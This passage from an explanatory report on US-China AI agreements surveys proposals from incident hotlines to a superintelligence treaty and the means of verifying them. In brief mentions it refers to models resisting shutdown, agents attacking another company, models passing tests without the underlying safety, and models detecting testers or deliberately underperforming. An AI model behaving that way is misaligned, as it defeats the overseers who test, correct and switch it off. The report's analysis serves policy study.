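After Covid-19 appeared in Wuhan, the grant became a political scandal, and the first Trump administration cancelled it in April 2020. Senator Rand Paul accused Anthony Fauci, whose institute within the NIH had paid for the work, of funding "gain-of-function" research, which makes a virus more infectious or more harmful. Fauci denied it, and much of the quarrel was about how to define the term. In one experiment, mice infected with a modified virus had become sicker than those infected with the original. The NIH said in 2021 that EcoHealth had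 failed to report this result promptly, but also that the project's viruses were too distantly related to the Covid-19 virus to have become it.

Nobody has established where the COVID-19 pandemic came from. Many virologists think the virus spread to people from animals at a Wuhan market. The CIA said in January 2025 that a laboratory accident was more likely, though it had low confidence. China has withheld data that might help settle the question.

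The political consequences did not depend on the answer. The NIH asked for the Wuhan institute's laboratory notebooks but never received them. In 2023 the US health department barred the institute from federal funding for ten years, and in January 2025 it barred EcoHealth for five. In May 2025 Trump ordered an end to federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in China and some other countries. That September he told the UN that the pandemic had come from "reckless experiments overseas", as The Washington Times reported. His administration has since introduced a government-wide policy on high-risk research, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Ending Dangerous Gain-of-Function Research*.

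The grants were hard to defend because the American funder could not see its partner's records and because some of the experiments could themselves have created a danger. An AI project in which, for example, an American foundation paid a Chinese laboratory to train a deceptive model for research would have both weaknesses. Scientists would be less open to criticism if they only compared ways of testing for deception and no money changed hands. But after an AI disaster, a politician looking for someone to blame might still blame them.

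## What agreements have been proposed?

Proposals for an agreement on AI range from a promise to report accidents to a treaty under which Washington and Beijing would jointly decide who may train a powerful model. Some people who want a strict treaty would still start with smaller steps. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a complete draft treaty and also lists steps that governments could take immediately. These include hotlines between American and Chinese officials, standards agreed with China for testing whether models help people make biological weapons, and an exchange of the locations of large data centres.

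### Warnings, tests and red lines

The least demanding step is for the two governments to warn each other of serious AI accidents, which they agreed to do in September 2026. Each would have to report promptly and answer the other's messages. This would reduce the risk of war through miscalculation, but it wouldn't prevent the accidents themselves.

Bessent said in November that he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing models. This might prevent some accidents and misuse. American and Chinese testers would show each other how they check whether a model can help someone make a pathogen or resists being switched off. Both countries would get better tests without either having to act on the results.

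That freedom is also the main weakness, because a company could run an improved test, get an alarming result and release the model anyway. Still, stronger agreements depend on better tests, because governments cannot limit a dangerous ability until they can measure it.

Joint red lines would go further by naming AI behaviours or uses that neither country may allow. Before Trump's trip to Beijing in May 2026, Sanders asked the two presidents to let top scientists share technical information and draw up red lines for dangerous behaviour, but he didn't list any. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, his office's one-page summary of a bill he announced in September, mentions two abilities that a regulator should make companies remove from their models: subverting shutdown commands and carrying out unauthorised cyberattacks. Either would make a plausible red line, since neither government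 gains from software that its own people cannot switch off. The Lima statement on nuclear weapons is already a red line of sorts, though it covers how people use AI rather than how AI behaves.

Red lines for behaviour are harder to keep, because a developer can cross one by accident. OpenAI did not choose to have its agents attack Hugging Face, and a promise that such a thing will never happen gives little assurance while nobody knows how to guarantee it. An agreement could instead set out what must happen after a line is crossed, for example that the developer stops using the model and both governments hear about it. Crossing a line would then also serve as the threshold for using the incident channel, which currently has none.

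### Notice of large training runs

Each government could also promise to tell the other before one of its companies trained a model above a certain size. The United States and the Soviet Union made a similar agreement in 1988, promising each other at least 24 hours' notice of long-range missile launches. Notice of training runs would make a rival's progress less surprising, which would weaken one motive for a pre-emptive strike. It would also give officials time to ask what precautions the developer had taken against losing control.

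A government must first know about the frontier training runs in its own country. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield 2024, published online July 2025) proposes that companies notify their own governments before every such run. Regulators might later demand a written case that the run is acceptably safe. Eventually they could refuse permission, as they already can for rocket launches and some high-risk biological experiments.

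Belfield uses a threshold of 10²⁶ floating-point operations (FLOP), a count of the elementary calculations used to train a model. This threshold had become a common trigger for extra scrutiny, partly through Biden's executive order on AI. Now that the order has been revoked, the United States would have to rebuild the domestic half of the system before it had much information to share with China.

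Giving notice of training runs could also speed up the race. In *Racing to the Precipice*, a model of an AI race, rivals who learn that they are almost level have the strongest reason to cut corners on safety. The two governments could share only the date and size of a run and keep the methods and results secret. But size alone gives some indication of a model's capability, because models trained with more compute are usually more capable.

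### Common testing standards

Common standards would require American and Chinese developers to apply the same tests and reach the same pass mark before releasing a model. On 23 September, as Xi's state visit began, Senator Maria Cantwell and 16 colleagues asked Trump to negotiate a formal agreement of this kind. In their letter, quoted in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping*, they called for standards for developing and testing models, oversight of models, human control of autonomous systems, and technology to verify that both sides comply. The summit produced a dialogue and an incident channel but no standards.

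Such standards mainly address misuse. They would give Washington some assurance about Chinese open-weight models, and Beijing some assurance about American models whose weights its experts cannot examine. Companies would bear most of the burden, since they would have to delay or retrain any model that failed to meet the standards. Both countries would probably also need new laws.

A bad standard could do harm by giving official approval to models that had only learned to pass the tests. DeepSeek V4 Pro's weaker results on private tests suggest this could happen. Each country could keep part of its tests secret, but the other would have to trust that the secret part was fair.

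### Institutions borrowed from nuclear power

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which took effect in 1970, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect their civilian nuclear plants. In return, they get access to peaceful nuclear technology. Five countries, including the United States and China, may keep their weapons but promise to negotiate disarmament.

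Belfield proposes a similar bargain for AI, with advanced chips as the reward for accepting supervision. It would involve four institutions:

- National regulators would require notice of frontier training runs, audit data centres and eventually decide whether a risky model could be released.
- An International AI Agency, modelled on the IAEA, would bring the national rules into line and check that countries applied them. It would also promote research and help countries share the benefits of AI. It would grow out of the existing network of government AI safety institutes.
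- A Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the NPT, would allow a country to import the most advanced AI chips only if the agency had certified its rules. A registry would give every such chip a unique number.
- An American-led partnership of allied governments and companies would gradually bring frontier training together at heavily guarded sites, beginning with a pilot project.

The proposal depends on only a few companies being able to make the necessary equipment. Belfield points out that between six and 59 manufacturers worldwide make each of the dual-use goods that nuclear exporters jointly control, whereas many steps in the production of AI chips depend on one to three companies. Frontier training is also becoming too expensive to hide easily. Belfield estimates that by 2030 a single run might require five gigawatts of power, as much as a city of a million people, and hundreds of billions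 of dollars of investment. He accepts that the case would be much weaker if developers learned to train the strongest models with far less compute or on chips scattered across many places.

The chips agreement could appeal to Beijing by letting Chinese developers buy chips they cannot buy now. American export controls single out Chinese companies by nationality, whereas under Belfield's scheme a country would qualify by regulating its AI properly. If Washington let China qualify on those terms, the United States would also learn far more about what Chinese developers did with the chips.

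The allied project, by contrast, would require China to accept international checks while its rivals pooled their money and chips to train models stronger than any it could build alone. China would be among the restricted states, rather than one of the privileged five as it is under the NPT. Belfield leaves "agreements with adversaries" to the fifth and last phase of the project. By then, the alliance would probably have a large lead and China would have had a strong reason to build its own chip industry.

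Belfield argues that a joint project would be safer, more legitimate and less adversarial than a giant project run by one technology company or one country. That is plausible if those are the alternatives, and most American allies would no doubt prefer it. But it would give a single institution control of the strongest AI, and Beijing has little reason to find an alliance less threatening than the United States alone. The regulators, the agency and the chips agreement could exist without the joint project, and a version of the plan meant to win Chinese cooperation would probably have to drop the project or invite China to join it.

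The nuclear model also offers little guidance on how to inspect the US and China, the two countries that matter most for AI. IAEA inspectors mainly check countries without nuclear weapons, and the five recognised nuclear powers, which include both, submit only the sites they choose.

### A mutual pause

In a mutual pause, both governments would order their companies to stop training more powerful models, either for a fixed period or until certain conditions were met. The idea became widely known in March 2023, when an open letter organised by the Future of Life Institute asked laboratories everywhere to pause such training for at least six months. A full pause is the last item on Amodei's list of possible deals with China.

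The main purpose of a joint pause is to prevent a loss of control by giving researchers time to work on safety without competitors overtaking them. Scher and colleagues think that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China stopped too, they estimate that a company elsewhere would probably take a couple of years to catch up, roughly four times as long. These estimates are rough, and both are too low if ChinaTalk is right that followers slow down when the leaders do.

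In exchange for the extra time, China would accept staying behind the United States while the pause lasted. American companies would lose revenue, and patients and businesses in both countries would wait longer for useful AI.

Opponents also worry that companies could stockpile chips and refine their methods during the pause, then make a sudden leap as soon as the ban on training expired. Governments could prevent this by restricting chips and research as well, but the agreement would then be close to a treaty against superintelligence.

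### Sanders's requests and his bill

In May 2026, Sanders asked Trump and Xi to adopt the scientists' red lines, ensure that AI models are "safe and effective", and make progress towards a treaty banning superintelligence. His statement left open who would decide whether a model was safe and how the two countries would enforce a ban.

Bernie Sanders's bill would settle some of these questions for the United States. He and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September and unveiled the legislation on 23 September. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), Sanders was the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban.

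The bill would permanently prohibit superintelligence and pause other advanced AI development until a new federal Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Companies would then need the department's approval to deploy advanced systems. The department would also monitor models for dangerous abilities and supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. People who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face the "corporate death penalty", or dissolution by the government. According to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*, Casar told reporters that the bill was also aimed at recursive self-improvement, where AI builds better versions of itself without human input, and at the use of AI to design nuclear and biological weapons.

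The bill would also make it American policy to prevent anyone in the world from developing superintelligence, through international agreements, coordination with allies and tools such as export controls (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*). Export controls may make an agreement with China harder to reach, since Beijing regards such controls as a reason to distrust American proposals.

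The scope of the ban depends on how it defines superintelligence. The summary of 3 September included any system that could "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. OpenAI released a model called Astra the same day, and its president, Greg Brockman, said that Astra might be powerful enough to count as AGI. The ban, as summarised, might therefore have applied to a product already on the market. By 23 September the sponsors were describing superintelligence as a system that exceeds human ability in most domains, or one that could destroy or disempower humanity. This is closer to what most researchers mean by the term, but a court would still need some way to measure it.

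Daniel Castro, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, called the bill a profound mistake in an ITIF statement (2026). He argued that it would sacrifice medical breakthroughs, scientific discoveries and lower costs over largely speculative dangers. He added that China would carry on regardless, so the United States would lose its lead without removing the risk. ITIF's *Banning AI Superintelligence Would Be a Historic Mistake* (2025) recommends monitoring incidents and auditing high-risk systems instead of a ban.

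Castro's description of a sweeping ban on future advances fits the broad early definition better than the later one, which would allow much progress with the department's approval. His point about China is stronger. The American pause would start regardless of what Beijing did, and setting up a department and writing its rules could easily take longer than the six months that Scher and colleagues think a lone pause would gain. Sanders replied that avoiding the most dangerous AI would ultimately require cooperation with China. That is a good reason to seek a treaty, but it doesn't explain why the United States should pause before it has one.

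Several employees of leading AI companies, including a safety researcher at OpenAI, endorsed the bill. But it is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

### A draft treaty against superintelligence

A draft of the treaty that Sanders asked for already exists. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit that has long warned of extinction from AI, published its 15 articles with a commentary in November 2025. They consider even a 10% chance of extinction unacceptable, and argue that the only adequate response is to prevent superintelligence until researchers know how to control it, which might take decades.

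They would prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. The draft therefore limits the compute used in training:

| Training run | Rule | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No oversight | 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would take about a week |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Advance report, approved methods only, and written permission from American and Chinese inspectors on site | The same chips would take about two years to reach the upper limit |
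| Over 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned | DeepSeek-V3 used about 3 × 10²⁴, and GPT-4 about 2 × 10²⁵ |
| Further training of a model that predates the treaty, over 10²³ FLOP | Banned | By mid-2025, 50 to 100 models had already used more than 10²⁴ |

The limit for new models would be about a twentieth of the computing power OpenAI used to train GPT-4, released in 2023. People could keep using existing models, partly because many are open-weight, so nobody could stop their use. Special permits would allow larger training runs for purposes such as medicine and self-driving cars.

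To make the limits enforceable, any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared building open to inspectors. By comparison, the American rule of November 2026 on renting chips to Chinese companies starts at about 750 H100s. Countries would have 120 days to find and list the chips covered by the agreement, and to move them if necessary. Inspectors would also track new AI chips from the factory, and any factory they could not monitor would have to stop making them. Members could normally sell AI chips only to one another.

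The most controversial article restricts research on better methods for training general-purpose AI, ways to spread training across many small sites, more powerful AI chips, and better ways to make them. An international technical body would decide which projects to monitor and which to ban. Members could not fund, publish or teach the banned research.

Scher and colleagues say such restrictions are normally a bad idea, but they think a limit on compute would soon fail without them. The compute needed to reach a given level of ability has been falling by a factor of about three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train today would take 10²² in a little over four years, and anyone with 16 chips could then train it in a week without oversight. A single invention can also bring years of progress at once. The transformer, the design behind today's chatbots, cut the compute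 required by a factor of about seven.

### Who would enforce the treaty?

An executive council would govern the treaty, with only the United States and China as members at first. It would act by consensus, so each country could block anything the other proposed. In an emergency, a technical body under the council could tighten or loosen the limits immediately, but the change would expire after 30 days unless the council approved it.

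Members would normally begin by imposing sanctions or visa bans on a violator, or by appealing to the UN Security Council. If these measures failed, or if there was no time to try them, a member could take what the draft calls "protective actions". These include sabotaging computers, seizing chips and, as a last resort, attacking a data centre. Other members would promise not to treat a proportionate attack as aggression or retaliate for it.

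This might work against a small country, but the council could do little about its founders, because China and the United States could each veto inspections of sites on their own soil. If one did, the other would have to choose between tolerating its suspicions and acting alone against a nuclear-armed rival. The draft's precedents include the Stuxnet computer attack on Iran's centrifuges, the air strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025 and the bombing of Iraq in 1998, but neither Iran nor Iraq had nuclear weapons.

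A member could leave after 12 months' notice, but it would first have to surrender or permanently disable its larger groups of AI chips and its equipment for making advanced chips. It would remain subject to protective actions after leaving. Scher and colleagues want to stop a country from building an AI industry inside the treaty and then leaving with it, as North Korea left the NPT and went on to test nuclear weapons. But it is hard to imagine an American president or a Chinese leader obeying these terms after deciding that the treaty endangered the country. The draft mentions stronger guarantees, such as switches that would let each country permanently disable the other's chips, but does not adopt them.

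Three criticisms are especially serious:

- **Power.** Washington and Beijing could amend the treaty without the consent of any other member. Governments would also have new reasons to monitor scientists. Scher and colleagues reply that without a treaty, one company might build superintelligence, which could give between one and ten people unprecedented power. They suggest safeguards such as narrow legal authority and public oversight, and the council could admit more countries.
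- **Useful research.** The draft explicitly protects work on specific applications, from drug discovery to climate models. But AI chips and smartphone chips come from some of the same production processes, so a limit on research into chipmaking would probably affect ordinary electronics too. A model for designing drugs might also benefit from the better general methods that the treaty would ban.
- **Cheating.** The more faithfully everyone else obeyed, the further ahead a secret project could get. The draft relies on inspections, intelligence agencies and rewards for whistleblowers, such as asylum, to make secrecy difficult. Scher and colleagues also regard the prize as an illusion, though that will deter only a government that shares their fears.

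The draft may also be out of date. It focuses on training because, in August 2025, existing models did not seem capable enough to speed up the creation of superintelligence by doing research themselves. If that has changed, inspectors would also have to monitor how people use finished models, which Scher and colleagues expect to be far more intrusive.

They acknowledge that no government was ready to sign such a treaty when they wrote it, so they also propose introducing it in stages, beginning with transparency and confidence-building measures.

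### How the proposals compare

Giving notice and adopting common standards would require the two countries to give up some secrecy and pride, and perhaps accept a few months' delay. A pause would be a much bigger sacrifice because they would have to give up progress in AI itself.

Trust and verification can partly replace each other. A warning about an incident needs little inspection, but it is useless if the recipient assumes it is a lie. A treaty might replace much of the trust with inspectors, but each country would still have to trust that the other was not hiding a project from the inspectors.

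| Proposal | Main cost to each country | Trust needed | Verification needed | Tried by 4 December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warn of incidents | Admitting failures to a rival | Some | Very little | Agreed, with no sign that it is operating |
| Exchange testing methods | Revealing what testers look for | Little | Very little | Announced by the American side only |
| Joint red lines | Giving up certain behaviours and uses | Moderate | Moderate to high | Only for decisions to use nuclear weapons |
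| Notice of large training runs | Revealing the pace of development | Moderate | Moderate | No |
| Common testing standards | Delaying models that fail | Moderate | Moderate to high | No |
| International agency and chips agreement | Accepting outside checks on national rules | Moderate | High | No |
| Mutual pause | Lost progress and revenue, and second place for China | High | High | No |
| Treaty against superintelligence | Strict limits on training, chips and research, perhaps for decades | High | Very high | No |

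## Could each side check that the other was complying?

Senior American officials doubted that anyone could verify an agreement on AI. But Connor Leahy of ControlAI, a non-profit that works on existential risk, argued in the Los Angeles Times in September 2026 that the two countries should monitor each other so that neither could pursue AI that improves itself. Much of the equipment needed for such monitoring does not exist yet, but researchers have worked out in some detail what it would have to do.

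*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) assumes that each country would first declare its large data centres and their uses. The other country would then check that the declared work took place as described, that it obeyed the rules, that the declared data centres did no other work, and that there were no undeclared data centres. A cheater would choose whichever check was easiest to beat, so if three of the checks each caught 95% of violations and the fourth caught 20%, the cheater would face only a 20% risk of being caught.

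### Finding large data centres

AI chips turn their electricity into heat, and satellites can see the equipment that removes it. A data centre with 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips draws 10 megawatts or more and needs a row of cooling towers or large chillers, although the building may cover only 2,000 square metres. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) points out that this much cooling is unusual for such a small building. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with only 3% of smaller ones.

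A data centre with 1,000 chips has cooling equipment that looks like a hospital's or a supermarket's, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an image-recognition program that found every data centre above 10 MW in its sample but missed all four smaller ones. This is a single small study, and intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

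Electricity records provide another clue, because an AI data centre draws nearly the same power day and night, while most commercial buildings use much less at night. But cryptocurrency mines also run constantly, and a foreign government needs the utility's cooperation to see the records. A country could also power a data centre off the grid. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce more than 100 MW.

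Satellites can already observe large sites without anyone's permission, and they reveal little beyond a building's location and rough size. A declared list of data centres is more sensitive, because an enemy could use it to choose targets. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted the same risk when they told each other where their nuclear bases were.

### Counting chips

A chip register would list each chip under the unique number that Belfield proposes and record every change of owner or location until the chip was destroyed. Inspectors would visit a random sample of chips to check that they were where the register listed them. This is feasible because TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced processors, three firms make the fast memory they need, and only ASML in the Netherlands makes the most advanced chipmaking machines.

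Chips already in use are harder to account for. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owner, but found the buildings for only 15% of them. Koopmanschap and Barten think a more thorough search would still leave roughly a million chips unaccounted for.

Smuggling adds to the uncertainty. In November 2026 Trump ordered a crackdown on companies suspected of illegally transferring Nvidia chips to China, his third such order of the year, according to Business Today's *Nvidia chip row effect?*. A register also has to include the chips China makes. TechRadar reported that Bessent said after the Shenzhen summit that Chinese companies were ordering few of Nvidia's H200s while they tried to build their own chips. Beijing would therefore have to let inspectors into its chip factories, where they would learn how fast its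 industry was catching up.

Some of the tools already exist because Washington needs them to enforce its export controls. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) classes video walkthroughs, in which an auditor remotely directs a live tour of a data centre, as relatively established but relatively invasive. Audits of how much computing power a cloud company supplies to each customer are still new. The paper suggests using export enforcement to test methods for a later international agreement. That makes technical sense, but Beijing may be slow to trust tools that Washington first developed to keep chips out of China.

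### Learning what the chips are doing

Inspectors who have found the chips still need to know whether they are training a forbidden model. The simplest method to understand is to repeat small parts of the training:

1. During training, the developer regularly saves a snapshot of the model and gives the inspectors a short code computed from it. The code, called a cryptographic commitment, does not reveal the model, but it would no longer match if the developer altered the snapshot.
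2. The inspectors choose several stretches of the training at random.
3. The developer loads the snapshots, data and program for those stretches into a computer that both countries trust.
4. That computer repeats the stretches and checks that the results are approximately the same.

Inspectors can learn a lot from a small sample. If 5% of the stretches of training were false, a random sample of 60 would include at least one false stretch about 95% of the time, however long the training had lasted. But a developer might be able to invent records that pass the check, and researchers have no complete defence against this yet. The method also can't rule out that the chips had time for other work besides the declared training.

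Sensors outside the chips could help fill that gap. Inspectors would measure the chips' power use, estimate how much the declared work should have needed, and ask about any large difference. Power readings are imprecise, however, so a small secret project could fall within the margin of error. Inspectors could also attach network taps to the cables to sample the data passing between chips, then compare it with what the declared work should produce. The most thorough taps would require manufacturers to redesign hardware that they often package together with the chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording only the data that enters or leaves a whole group of chips. This is less intrusive, but like all these devices, it would not help with undeclared chips.

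The chips could also monitor themselves. Each would run only approved system software and sign a record of its work. This would give inspectors the clearest view, but each government would have to trust the other country's chips. Researchers have repeatedly broken similar security features, and manufacturers usually cannot repair a hardware flaw in a chip they have already sold. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing four million H100s would cost about $120 billion.

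All these methods need access to some of a laboratory's most valuable secrets, including its model weights, training data and code. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a report from Oxford University's Martin AI Governance Initiative, proposes a neutral data centre that both countries would build and guard. Developers would send their secrets there encrypted. The centre's computers would run the agreed checks, and ideally only the result would leave the building. A single successful hack could expose both countries' best models, so the security would have to withstand two of the world's most capable intelligence services.

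Harack and colleagues are fairly optimistic about the timetable. They estimate that engineers could design, build and install monitoring devices outside the chips in as little as several months, and that governments could verify compliance with rules on data-centre computing after five years of serious effort. Several months seems too short for a full system, since accurate monitoring might require a device for every AI chip, which would mean millions of devices. Harack and colleagues also see potential in "confidential computing", a feature of some existing chips that lets two parties run a calculation without seeing each other's data, but Baker and colleagues expect that skilled attackers could defeat the current versions. Britain's AI Security Institute has used the feature in a pilot project with Anthropic, but a company that wants the test to work is a much easier partner than a hostile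 government.

### Testing finished models

Foreign testers can examine a released model without help from the developer's government, as British and American testers did with Kimi K3. They can learn most from open-weight models. If a model is available only through a company's website, a dishonest company might recognise the testers and give them safer answers. In either case, the testers learn nothing about models the company has not released.

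The neutral data centre could run one country's tests on the other's unreleased models. The testers could not steal the model, and the developer could not see the questions in advance and train the model to pass. The results would still be sensitive, because a government would learn whether its rival's model was good at hacking or designing pathogens.

These tests would need the same kind of secure computers as the checks on training, as well as better questions. Even a perfectly secure test cannot show whether a model scored low because it lacks a dangerous ability, because the testers failed to bring that ability out, or because the model deliberately did badly.

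Neither government is well equipped to check the other's compliance. Lee and Hedlin write in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, a Spanish-language commentary, that the US Commerce Department's AI testing centre has an annual budget of $15 million, compared with almost $90 million for its British counterpart. They add that China has no specialised central body for AI safety and divides the job among several agencies.

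### Looking for secret projects

The most direct way to check a suspicious building is to send inspectors inside. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as ready for use now, but says it is labour-intensive and cannot provide continuous monitoring. Inspectors could live near the largest sites, as US regulators have done at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. For undeclared sites, the Chemical Weapons Convention offers a model. Any member can demand a short-notice inspection anywhere in another member's territory, and the other has no right to refuse. No member has ever used this power, which suggests that Washington and Beijing would find it politically difficult to use against each other.

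Inspectors also need to know where to look, and employees could tell them. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 listed 287 contributors, not counting Microsoft staff, and Google's paper on Gemini listed 1,254. Under a whistleblower programme, inspectors would regularly meet employees in person, so that an employer could not easily block contact between them. Employees could see some of what their company had declared and privately report anything false. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) suggests rewards like those of the US securities regulator, which pays informants 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects. Scher's draft treaty offers informants asylum, which could also extend to their families.

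Such a programme needs no new technology, and asking employees only narrow questions would protect most trade secrets. But a government could staff a secret project with a small, loyal and closely watched team. Asylum is no use to people who cannot leave the country, and either government might now prosecute an engineer who revealed a secret project to the other. Even the vast Soviet germ weapons programme lasted more than 15 years before a defector exposed it. As AI does more of the engineering, fewer people may know about a project.

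Intelligence agencies already intercept messages, hack and recruit spies, and they can use these methods to look for violations without the other side's consent. Proving an accusation is harder, because publishing the evidence may reveal how the government got it.

### How visible is a large training run?

A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold at which Belfield would require companies to notify their governments, illustrates what outsiders could detect. An H100 chip can perform at most about 10¹⁵ operations per second in the number format developers commonly use for training. At 40% of that maximum, a typical rate in practice, the run would take 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds, or about 2.9 million chip-days. It would keep 100,000 chips busy for 29 days, or 10,000 chips for 290 days.

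The table assumes 1.3 kilowatts per chip, the figure implied by *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. The last column follows Koopmanschap and Barten's estimates.

| H100 chips | Power | Days for 10²⁴ FLOP | Days for 10²⁵ FLOP | Days for 10²⁶ FLOP | Can satellites find the site? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.13 MW | 290 | 2,900 | 29,000 | No |
| 1,000 | 1.3 MW | 29 | 290 | 2,900 | Unlikely |
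| 10,000 | 13 MW | 3 | 29 | 290 | Usually, unless someone hides it |
| 100,000 | 130 MW | Less than 1 | 3 | 29 | Yes, and it is difficult to hide |

A company that wanted to finish a training run of 10²⁶ operations within a few months would therefore need a site that satellites can normally find. By one estimate, only about 500 data centres worldwide exceed 10 MW, which is a manageable number to check. With 1,000 chips, the company could stay hidden, but the run would take eight years and the model would be long out of date by the end.

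Newer chips make hiding a run easier. By Nvidia's specifications, a B200 does slightly more than twice the work of an H100 while using about 40% more power. Around 4,400 of them could finish the same run in 290 days on roughly 8 MW, which is too small for satellites to detect reliably.

Since 100,000 H100s can complete the training run in a month, annual inspections would be too slow even at a known site. Inspectors would need devices that monitored the site continuously, or a permanent office there.

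### Better algorithms and scattered chips

If algorithms keep improving at the recent rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today will take 10²⁴ in a little over four years. A developer could then train it in 29 days on 1,000 H100s, in a building that looks like any other commercial building from above.

Governments could lower the threshold, but they would then have to watch many more places. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 10,000 to 30,000 data centres above 0.1 MW, the size of a site with about 100 H100s. They conclude that finding hidden sites is the first part of verification to fail as the threshold falls. A chip register and devices at declared sites would still work at lower thresholds than that, because they track individual chips. At very low thresholds, the most powerful gaming processors also start to matter, and nobody has a plan for registering all of them.

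Developers are also learning to spread a training run over several sites, each of which may be too small to attract attention. Harack and colleagues deliberately assume that developers will soon be able to do this with little loss of efficiency. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which drafted the treaty against superintelligence, is more confident that cheating would be caught. Its paper *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* argues that a combination of methods would be highly likely to expose a secret operation. That confidence is easier to share once the treaty is working and inspectors have registered most of the chips than at the start, when perhaps a million might be missing.

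Research on better algorithms leaves the fewest traces. Scher cites a study which found that developers had made about half the innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. He knows of no method that could reliably find every such group of chips in the world. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers would still need to run bigger, more visible tests before relying on an idea. A legal ban would also discourage most people. Scher guesses that research effort would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, but calls this speculative.

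Baker and colleagues conclude that verification probably cannot keep a particular AI ability out of reach indefinitely. It can let governments watch the most advanced models and prepare defences before the same abilities become cheap. This is a reasonable way to prepare for hackers or engineered diseases, but it is less reassuring to people who fear losing control of AI, because they do not know what defence would work.

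### Which agreements could the two countries check?

The American officials' doubts are justified for any limit on training that Washington and Beijing might sign today, but less so for more modest agreements. Each country can try the testing methods it receives from the other and see whether a joint institution has received the money or chips that members promised. Satellites can also confirm the location of most large data centres.

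Each side could only partly check whether the other was giving warning of AI incidents. If an AI attacks a foreign company, the victim will probably notice, but the other country may never learn of an accident inside a laboratory, and the laboratory's own government may not either. Lee and Hedlin point out that no American federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents, and that the White House accord of September 2026 does not require it either. The two countries have so far relied largely on direct contact between senior officials, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026).

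Several years of investment in registers, monitoring devices and a neutral data centre could make it possible to check compliance with limits on large training runs. Governments would have to start before they agreed on the limits, or the equipment would not be ready when they needed it. They could also keep AI data centres away from secret military equipment, so that future inspectors would have less to spy on. Some joint thinking has begun. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Chinese and Western authors, argued in late November that verification could widen the scope for cooperation between the two countries.

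No known method can reliably check a promise to keep humans involved in military decisions, such as the one Bessent reported from Shenzhen. A drone that waits for a person's permission to fire may look identical to one that does not, and a software update might turn one into the other. An inspector who examined the software would also learn how the weapon worked. Harack and colleagues expect only limited verification of such weapons even after five years of effort.

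The table combines their ratings for computing rules, shared resources and weapons with what the methods above imply for the other proposals.

| Agreement | Can the other side check it now? | What about after several years of investment? |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange testing methods or pool resources | Yes | Yes |
| Declare the location of large data centres | Mostly | Yes, except for well-hidden or small sites |
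| Warn of serious incidents | Only if the incident becomes visible | Better, with reporting laws and whistleblowers |
| Give notice of large training runs | Partly, through satellites and intelligence | Probably |
| Test models before release | Only after release | Probably, but the tests may miss dangers |
| Limit or pause large training runs | No | Probably, until efficient training makes small sites sufficient |
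| Ban small-scale research on better algorithms | No | No known reliable method |
| Keep humans involved in military decisions | No | Only to a limited extent |

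## How do American and Chinese AI scientists meet, and what limits their contact?

American and Chinese scientists can study how to verify an AI agreement long before their governments reach one. Most contact between the two countries' AI researchers is ordinary academic work. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) reports that they work together more than researchers from any other pair of countries. In AI safety, China overtook Britain in 2017 as the main source of foreign co-authors for American researchers, although most American papers on the subject have no foreign author.

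A much smaller group, whose meetings resemble the Pugwash conferences of the Cold War, tries to influence governments.

### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

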